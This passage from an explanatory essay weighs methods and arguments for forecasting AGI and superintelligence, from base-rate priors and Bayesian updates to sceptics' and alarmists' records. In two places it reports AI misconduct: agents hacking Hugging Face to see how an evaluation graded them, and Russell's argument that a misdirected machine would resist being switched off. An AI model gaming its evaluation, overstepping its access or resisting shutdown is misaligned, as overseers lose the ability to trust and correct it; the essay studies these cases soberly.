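Davidson combined these methods, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. Based on his results, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a 50% chance only after 2100. It wrongly lists his first-trial probability as 4%, which is the calendar-year estimate for 2036.

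One objection to assuming a constant chance of success is that nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested models in which researchers have to finish several tasks, one after another. In these models the chance starts very low, but after about fifty years it is within a factor of two of his simpler estimate. This holds only because the models assume nothing about how many tasks remain. If you know that several difficult tasks are still unsolved, the chance should be lower.

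A more serious weakness is that the method leaves out how capable AI is and how fast it's improving. Davidson did this deliberately, to provide a starting point to which people could add such evidence. In 2021 the omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI was plainly not on the verge of AGI. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, which it hadn't, the method alone would lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

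The evidence he left out now strongly supports a higher estimate. A mathematician has used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI agents complete many more freelance projects to a professional standard than they did a year ago. Effort has also grown faster than he assumed. His central estimate was that developers would spend $1 billion on computation for the largest AI system of 2036, up from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. That looks low beside what technology companies now invest in data centres and chips. His 8% is a useful record of what someone could infer from effort and failure alone, but it's a poor estimate for 2026.

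Suppose progress like this is ten times as likely in a world where AGI will arrive by 2036 as in one where it won't. A person who started at 4.6% should then move to about 33%, and one who started at Laplace's 12% should move to about 58%. The factor of ten is invented, and a sceptic might prefer two, which would give about 9% and 21%. The factor matters at least as much as the starting point, and nobody can work it out from the number of years since 1956.

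### How much is a warning worth after false alarms?

Laplace's rule accounts for AGI not having arrived, but not for experts having repeatedly said it would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with evidence, can account for both.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that when AGI really is less than ten years away, experts say so 95% of the time. They are also prone to false alarms, and say so in 60% of the decades when it isn't. Before hearing from them, you think the chance is 12%. In 1,000 decades like this one, you would expect:

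| | AGI arrives within ten years | AGI does not arrive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts say "within ten years" | 114 | 528 | 642 |
| Experts don't say so | 6 | 352 | 358 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The experts give the warning in 642 decades and are right in 114 of them, or about 18%. So the warning should raise your estimate from 12% to 18%, even though it's wrong more than four times out of five. If they don't give the warning, your estimate should drop below 2%.

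How much the warning is worth depends on how often they give it falsely:

| False alarms in decades when AGI does not arrive | Your estimate after a warning |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 18% |
| 95% | 12% |

In the last row, the experts give the warning equally often whether or not it's true, so hearing it leaves the estimate at 12%. The estimate would fall below 12% only if experts were more likely to predict AGI when it was far away than when it was close. That could happen if, for example, researchers became more cautious as they learned how much work remained, but a list of missed dates doesn't show that it does.

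It is easy to count the same failures twice. The starting estimate of 12% already reflects seventy years without AGI. The missed forecasts belong in the false-alarm rate, which limits how far a new forecast should raise that estimate. Someone who cuts the estimate from 12% to 5% because "they always say that" is treating weak evidence for AGI as evidence against it.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a warning. Somebody has predicted thinking machines within ten or twenty years in almost every decade since the 1950s, so another such prediction is very weak evidence. The same forecast from most researchers would be stronger evidence, because they have made it less often. Most computer scientists in the 1972 survey expected a longer wait, and so did the median member of the expert panel in the spring of 2026. The current warnings come mainly from company leaders and from forecasters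 who follow AI closely, so their weight depends on those people's own records, which are better than the sceptics' on recent AI progress.

### Multiplying the steps

Instead of starting from past failures, a forecaster can list everything that has to happen and multiply the chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for a competition run by Open Philanthropy. By "transformative AGI" they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and that is already in use on a large scale. They gave each step a chance on the assumption that the steps before it had succeeded:

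| Step needed by 2043 | Chance given in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Major progress in mathematics, software and driving; many freelance projects still fail |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | Largely true for mathematics and software; doubtful for physical work |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Affordable for many tasks; unknown for those AI can't yet do |
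| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Far from achieved |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | Very large investment under way |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Has not done so; 16 years remain |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | The same |
| No derailment by war | 70% | The same |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% | The same |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | The same |

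Multiplying the ten chances gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a method like this is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each would give only 11%, and ten at 90% would give 35%.

Multiplying the chances of each step is valid if each figure is the chance of that step given all the earlier ones, but people find this hard to judge. Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of passing each of two chambers, which nearly always vote the same way because the same party controls both. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance is close to 50%. Progress on AI algorithms, running costs and robots could be linked in a similar way, because an AI good enough to do most research could help engineers cut running costs and improve robots.

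Davidson showed that assuming steps are independent can badly mislead a forecaster. In one of his calculations, AGI needs 1,000 separate achievements, of which researchers have finished 997. If the last three are independent and each has a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of finishing all three is 0.8%. This calculation ignores the 997 successes, which most people would take as a sign that the last three were within reach.

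Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and replied that they had allowed for connections between the steps, which can raise or lower the total. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than the world of 2023, but thought it would also face a higher risk of war, since a country that fell behind might lash out.

Another objection is that some steps may be avoidable. On the learning step, "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" argues that people acquire most skills over 20 to 30 years by trying something, seeing the result and trying again. An AI chef couldn't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person could. According to the paper, if AI had to learn this way, its inventors might have the right algorithms and hardware by 2043 but no trained AI chemists or lawyers until 2073. The argument may still hold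 for physical skills such as baking, but it already looks wrong for much mental work, because developers can train a model on huge amounts of text and on problems whose answers a computer can check, then run as many copies as they can afford.

Their argument about algorithms has also held up only in part. They pointed out that AI had failed to master driving and radiology despite years of investment, and listed 31 forecasts of driverless cars made since 1940. They judged 27 overoptimistic and left the other four open. Eight of the 31 came from Musk, so the list contains fewer independent failures than it seems. Three years later, driverless taxis are in regular service, but AI has not replaced radiologists.

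The lowest chance was for cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human-level AI would cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware, and thought that hardware would become only about a hundred times cheaper within 15 years. Nobody can check this directly until such an AI exists, but customers already pay for models that do some professional work, which they would not do at anywhere near $1 million an hour. The estimate therefore looks far too high for that work and may be too high for the rest.

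Suppose someone gives the algorithms a 90% chance, fast learning 80%, low running costs 50% and sufficient chips and power 70%, and leaves the other figures alone. The total rises from 0.4% to about 6%, or to nearly 10% if they also drop the robots because they only want to know about mental work. The five possible interruptions together then lower the total more than any single technical step, since they leave only a 38% chance even if every technical step succeeds.

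Even the original 0.4% was not an estimate for superintelligence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that an AI as intelligent as a person, able to advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers, would not count if it cost too much to run. If an AI company built a system far more capable than any scientist, but did so without robots and at great expense, their forecast would still be correct.

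## What lessons do writers draw about superintelligence?

Writers draw opposite lessons from the same missed dates. Some say people should discount forecasts of superintelligence and worry about the money going into it. Others say that AI's recent results matter more than the history of fusion and Mars, and that governments should prepare even though nobody knows the date. The record is a good reason to discount the predicted dates, but it doesn't justify ignoring superintelligence. Several well-known arguments on both sides also depend on facts about AI that have since changed.

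### The promise sounds familiar

Donovan, the fusion advocate who recognised the sales pitch for superintelligence, also says promoters often claim that their field can reach the next stage without first solving its hardest problems. Fusion companies, for example, name dates for power plants although nobody has shown that a plant can breed its own tritium. Investors could therefore ask which hard problem a promoter has left out, a more useful question than whether the promise sounds like hype. For AI agents, one such problem is reliability, since even the best still fail at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

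In December 2025, Donovan dismissed language models as "fancy predictive text" and preferred specialised scientific tools. That contrast no longer holds, because within a year a mathematician had used a general-purpose model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Donovan also complained that nobody knows how to measure superintelligence, which is still true.

Despite its title, *Five technological achievements! (That we won't see any time soon.)* (Muir, 2025) lists six technologies that Doug Muir, who writes for the blog Crooked Timber, doesn't expect by 2050: a crewed return trip to Mars, asteroid mining, commercial fusion power, a revolution in superconductors, useful new physics and a revival of airships. The list doesn't include AI. One reader suggested adding a conscious machine, but a machine could be superintelligent without being conscious.

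Muir argues mostly from specific obstacles. A crew on Mars would probably have to get water from the planet's ice, and he thinks engineers are at least ten years from testing this even on a small scale. He wouldn't be surprised by a continuous fusion reaction within ten years, but he bets that no commercial fusion reactor will supply electricity by 2050 for less than three times the price of the most expensive ordinary source. He would still win if a fusion company sold power to the grid above that price. He also notes that people in 1940 correctly predicted commercial atomic power within 20 years.

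Little has happened since September 2025 to undermine Muir's sceptical forecasts about fusion and Mars, and Musk's turn to the Moon makes the Mars forecast more likely to prove right. But the list leaves out AI, so citing it against superintelligence is a stretch. Muir shows that a person can be very sceptical about fusion and Mars without extending the doubt to AI, though the omission doesn't mean that he expects superintelligence.

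In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, treats superintelligence and Mars settlement as parts of one ideology of technological salvation. He argues that its believers reduce social problems to technical ones, and that the promise of a limitless future lets technology companies present their growth as a moral duty. Becker also appears in an episode called "AGI is Scientifically Impossible" on the podcast that produced The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*.

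Becker is right that Mars settlement and superintelligence share promoters and language. Musk runs a rocket company and an AI company that are now one business, and he presents Mars as a way of preserving consciousness. But many people who expect superintelligence have no interest in Mars, and the overlap is evidence only about why people make promises. Cosmic radiation makes it hard to live on Mars whatever Musk believes, and it has no bearing on whether a computer can do research.

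The claim that AGI is impossible needs a separate argument. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell responded to a report's claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible. He asked what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Becker's book came out before AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad or solved a Millennium Prize problem. Those results don't undermine his account of the ideology, but they make it harder to dismiss everything its believers predict as fantasy.

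The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. It is reasonable to suspect anyone with something to sell, though company leaders did better than outsiders in Todd's review of recent AI forecasts. Executives' promises resemble those made for earlier technologies, which is a reason to expect superintelligence somewhat later than they predict, but not to assume the opposite of whatever they say.

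### Expectations can do harm even if the technology fails

Donovan doubts that people could simply move on if superintelligence doesn't arrive on time, because by then society will already have reorganised itself around the promise. In his account, governments and companies will have put money into a dirty electricity grid instead of clean energy, and into teaching by language model instead of schools. He also fears that they will have weakened social safety nets and dismantled the systems that monitor the climate.

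Some advocates answer that superintelligence would solve problems such as climate change, so developing it should come first. Donovan replies that a superintelligence would still need accurate information about the world. If nobody measures a glacier in 2027, for example, no later machine can take that measurement. This is his best argument because it holds even if the optimists are right about when superintelligence will arrive.

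Cegłowski describes a similar effect in space exploration. He writes that as long as Musk was promising landings within two years, it made little sense to argue for a NASA mission to Mars, or for sending robots on rockets that Starship would soon make obsolete. In 2017 Musk told the *Washington Post* that SpaceX would run a regular cargo route to Mars, "like a train leaving the station" every 26 months, so that scientists could plan experiments around it. The following month, SpaceX abandoned Red Dragon, the modest capsule that was supposed to start the route. Cegłowski thinks Musk could still launch a Red Dragon with his own money.

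A researcher who trusted that timetable could have wasted years, but Cegłowski doesn't name any mission cancelled because of it. Governments had been abandoning plans for crewed Mars missions since 1969, long before SpaceX existed. NASA also shelved its plan to bring back Martian rocks after the estimated cost rose into the billions, according to Muir. Musk's promises probably discouraged some proposals, but other causes explain most of the missing missions.

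The same caution applies to AI. If Amazon spent less on data centres, its shareholders would not give the difference to schools or climate research. AI diverts resources more directly when a government changes its own budget, when data centres compete with factories for electricity, or when AI companies hire scientists away from other fields. Some of the cuts Donovan lists have supporters who would want them even without superintelligence. He partly accepts this, since he calls the whole thing a political project whose backers may welcome the damage.

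Economists and lawyers have made a financial version of the argument. *Russell's Teapot*, a page from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that the whole cycle of AI overinvestment rests on the claim that superintelligence is near. It cites AGI forecasts from Musk and Altman (possibly 2026) and from Amodei and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia (around 2029). Scherer's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* warns that even policymakers who criticise AI accept that it is revolutionary, and so miss the speculative bubble growing around it.

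INET's account leaves out the customers, who pay OpenAI and Anthropic large sums for current tools. Investors are still betting heavily on future models, but they could earn a good return from AI that falls well short of superintelligence.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Maybe that a prediction can be a command disguised as a description. If managers believe AI will do their employees' jobs next year, they may buy it and reorganise the company, and so help make the forecast true. Forecasts can increase sales and redundancies in this way, but they can't produce superintelligence if the methods aren't capable of it, just as decades of confident fusion forecasts didn't make plasma easier to confine.

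Failed promises often harm people who didn't make them. That is a good reason to protect schools and scientific instruments from budgets that assume superintelligence will arrive by a particular date, but not a reason to think superintelligence is less likely.

### Change at the pace of ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society gradually. Their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, attacked exaggerated claims for AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own, and they think people can and should keep control of it.

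Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use them, each of which takes time. Factory owners could buy electric motors decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. This view also fits the finding that AI has increased programmers' activity far more than it has increased software releases.

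Critics object to both the word "normal" and the argument. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It gives more weight to whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan expects, as he seems to, a gradual path over a few decades to something very like AGI, which could replace people in much of what they do. The education writer Watters (2026), a critic of AI, also rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

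Much of this argument is about a word, but there is also a factual dispute over whether AI can improve quickly while most of the economy adopts it slowly. It could, because AI companies can use new models in their own research without waiting for other industries to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore better supported as a forecast of how fast AI will change ordinary work than of how capable it can become.

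In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tried to clear up misunderstandings of their earlier essay in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They noted that interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. But they argued that anyone who changed their view of where AI was heading because of one product couldn't have had much reliable evidence to begin with. The same reasoning applies to someone who expects superintelligence next year because of one impressive proof.

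Both pieces appeared before hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. AI safety researchers mostly saw this as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In September, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) set out a "middle ground" between those researchers and cybersecurity specialists.

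Incidents like this show that AI agents can damage another organisation before most customers have adopted them. Customers may still adopt AI slowly, but that is more reassuring about jobs than about safety.

### Warnings of catastrophe have failed too

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) applies the record of failed forecasts to fears about AI. After the First World War, for example, a British prime minister and many others said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought a nuclear war was coming and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller also cites the fears about Japan, China and terrorism that followed the Cold War.

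Other writers make similar lists. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recalls a 1964 article announcing that the world had entered an age of famine, and warnings in the early 1970s that the planet, which now has about 8 billion people, couldn't support 4 billion. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds nuclear war, pollution and global warming.

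Mueller points out that people who say AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can claim they were 90% right if people are still here in ten years. Morgenthau's prediction did not allow for that defense.

Forecasts of 10% can sometimes be tested, however, if there are enough of them. Suppose people had given 10% chances to 20 unrelated catastrophes. If the figures were right, there would be a 12% chance that none happened, so their absence would prove little. With 50 such forecasts, that chance would be about 0.5%, and if none happened, that would be strong evidence that the forecasts were exaggerated. Mueller's examples can't be tested this way because most have no probability attached, and several are versions of the same fear of nuclear war.

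Lists of this kind have a worse problem when the warning is about extinction, because nobody would be left to record an accurate one. The record will contain only false alarms, however large the danger was. Russell made fun of treating such a record as reassurance in 2019, when he included the claim that machines can't kill millions of people because they never have among the arguments that hardly deserve an answer.

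Failed warnings of smaller disasters are better evidence, since people would have survived to record the accurate ones. But several of Mueller's and CSIS's cases are less clear than they look. The war people feared in the 1920s came and killed tens of millions, though armies almost never used chemical weapons in battle. The world avoided mass famine partly because plant breeders developed wheat and rice with much higher yields. The planet has warmed roughly as climate scientists expected, even if some popular writers exaggerated the consequences.

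Mueller himself agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that people can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. They are unlikely to make that decision unless somebody warns them. Some warnings may have turned out wrong because people acted on them and prevented the harm.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a critic of AI hype, treats Coxon as reliable on what people inside those companies think, but regards his claim about human extinction as speculation. Marcus thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made it harder to deal with the harm AI already does.

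Marcus's distinction is useful because a forecast of superintelligence can be wrong while a forecast of catastrophe is right, or the reverse. Superintelligence could arrive without doing great harm, and weaker AI could help someone cause a disaster. Mueller gives good reasons to distrust anyone who is certain of doom, but his list is almost no help in predicting when superintelligence will arrive, and it can't show that a 10% risk is zero.

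### When does direct evidence outweigh the record?

People who take superintelligence seriously argue that the history of fusion and Mars missions matters less now that anyone can test what AI does. On this view, a record of missed deadlines is much more useful before a technology's progress can be observed directly.

Dan Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, accepts much of this. He thinks a responsible sceptic has to acknowledge how quickly AI is improving and should not confidently predict that progress is about to stop. According to METR figures he cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019, and every three or four months from 2024. Over two years, doubling every seven months makes the tasks about 11 times longer, while doubling every three and a half months makes them about 116 times longer.

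Williams still starts from doubt because extraordinary events are rare. The superintelligence view, as he describes it, consists of three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce machines far beyond any human, and those machines will transform the world within years. He finds no decisive argument against any of them, and thinks this should strongly influence what governments do.

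The evidence isn't equally direct for all three. Anyone can check a proof or run a test, and METR has estimated that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But nobody has seen a machine far beyond any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, or an economy run by one. Forecasters can only predict either by extending a trend from today's models, and Simon's record is still a fair reason to be cautious about doing that.

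Sceptics' evidence can also go out of date. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that sixty years after Good described the intelligence explosion, none of the developments it required had appeared, including sustained recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps making better AI. That was a fair reading in November 2025. A year later, AI was speeding up AI research, though people still directed the work and nobody knew how long the effect would last. El Louadi's claim that none of the required developments had appeared is now too strong, although the full explosion hasn't happened.

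### The people who took AI seriously early

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and found many of them worried about AI. He wrote on the news site Vox that he feared they were neglecting poor people and animals for a technology that didn't exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he says it is now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

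Several people Matthews met there became important in the field. Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell shaped the personality of its model Claude. Matthews had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, insurers, banks and mainstream computer scientists would already be preparing. He now thinks they are worse at predicting the future than he supposed, or have less reason to try.

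Matthews also cites forecasts that people could check. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came out of the same community, predicted AI's progress in 2025 very accurately, though they greatly underestimated the companies' revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment for 2026. When Matthews wrote, the total was heading for $650 to $700 billion, and by December the estimate for four companies alone was above $720 billion. Williams adds that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI development up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

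Matthews works for a large funder of AI safety research, formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he has a professional interest in this lesson. His examples are also easy to remember because those people succeeded. A fair test would include everyone at the 2015 conference and count their failed forecasts. Elon Musk was on its main panel, and several of his predicted dates for AI were too early.

Matthews claims that in 2015 he should have listened to the people who were right about AI's importance instead of laughing, and the evidence supports him. It supports any particular date less strongly, because these people disagree about what comes next. Matthews doesn't ask readers to accept everything they say. He is still extremely sceptical of 30% annual economic growth and doesn't expect factories run by AI-directed robots soon. He also mentions the Extropians, futurists of an earlier generation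 whose speculations turned out badly.

### Overpopulation on Mars

On March 9, 2016, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a conference in San Francisco, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." The line became a favourite of critics of AI alarm. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng thought such robots might be possible some day and didn't mind other people forming committees to study the danger, but didn't want to sit on one. He was more concerned about jobs, which he expected AI to start replacing "in the next couple of years", and suggested paying people to study.

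Ng's comparison of dangerous AI to overpopulation on Mars depends on the order of events. Before Mars can have too many people, settlers have to land, build a settlement and raise several generations. Each step would give people time to notice the problem and respond. If dangerous AI is at the end of a similar sequence, early work on it is probably wasted, just as rules written in 1969 for governing a Martian city would still be useless today.

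In 2019, Russell rejected Ng's comparison of worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. In that case, people would be in danger as soon as they arrived, so they would have to solve the problem before leaving.

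Work on Mars missions so far gives some support to both Russell and Ng. In 2018 Musk published a design in which the first arrivals would work on a pilot plant to make the fuel that might later take them home, which is close to Russell's joke. On the other hand, small, early tests by robots showed that Martian soil contains perchlorates, salts that can harm people, long before anyone was at risk from them, as Ng's argument would suggest.

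Writers mainly disagree about how much warning people will get and whether they can fix a very capable AI after building it, so the Mars comparison can't settle which analogy fits AI. Russell thought people might be unable to fix it, because a machine that pursues the wrong goal has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. The agents that hacked Hugging Face are a small example of software pursuing a goal in a way its makers didn't want. But they gave people a warning before AI had reached superintelligence, so they don't prove that people will be unable to correct the first serious failure.

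Both men's premises are out of date. Ng made his remark the day after a Google program beat a champion at Go, when even the best AI could do only narrow tasks, which is no longer true. His forecast about jobs was too early, since AI hadn't replaced workers on a large scale by 2018. Russell wrote that people gave "very little thought" to what would happen if AI research succeeded, but many researchers now work on that question. He also assumed that developers would give a machine one fixed objective. They now train language models in several stages and mostly direct them in ordinary language, so the problem of a wrong goal remains but takes a different form.

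Russell and Ng both kept their positions. In 2023 Russell signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Ng, who still thought AGI was decades away, argued publicly against it. In October 2025 Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

### Preparing without a date

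Russell's more important argument, which doesn't depend on the Mars comparison, is that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. He wrote that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody knows when or whether superintelligence will arrive. That uncertainty makes it harder to decide how much to spend on preparing, but it doesn't justify spending nothing.

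In November 2026, two forecasters who disagree about when AI will surpass human experts agreed that society needs a workable plan whichever of them is right (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, an economist and AI researcher, gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If Erdil's median date is right, people should already have started on any safeguard that takes 15 years to develop.

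How much the odds matter depends on the price of the preparation. In a hypothetical case, a measure costs $10 billion and would prevent $500 billion of damage if very capable AI arrives before 2029. It is worth buying if the chance of that is above 2%, so Erdil and Kokotajlo should both support it. At $200 billion, the same measure would be worth buying only if the chance were above 40%, so Kokotajlo should support it and Erdil should not. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should reject it at either price.

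This also answers part of Donovan's complaint. A government that closes its climate observatories because it expects superintelligence to fix the climate is relying on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Repairing weak computer security doesn't depend on such a forecast, since hackers with ordinary AI are already a threat. Véliz recommends preparation over prediction, and measures that are useful whether or not superintelligence arrives soon are the easiest to defend. Expensive or restrictive measures, such as a long pause in AI development, are harder to defend. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify them, so their supporters have to argue about the probabilities and what the measures would achieve.
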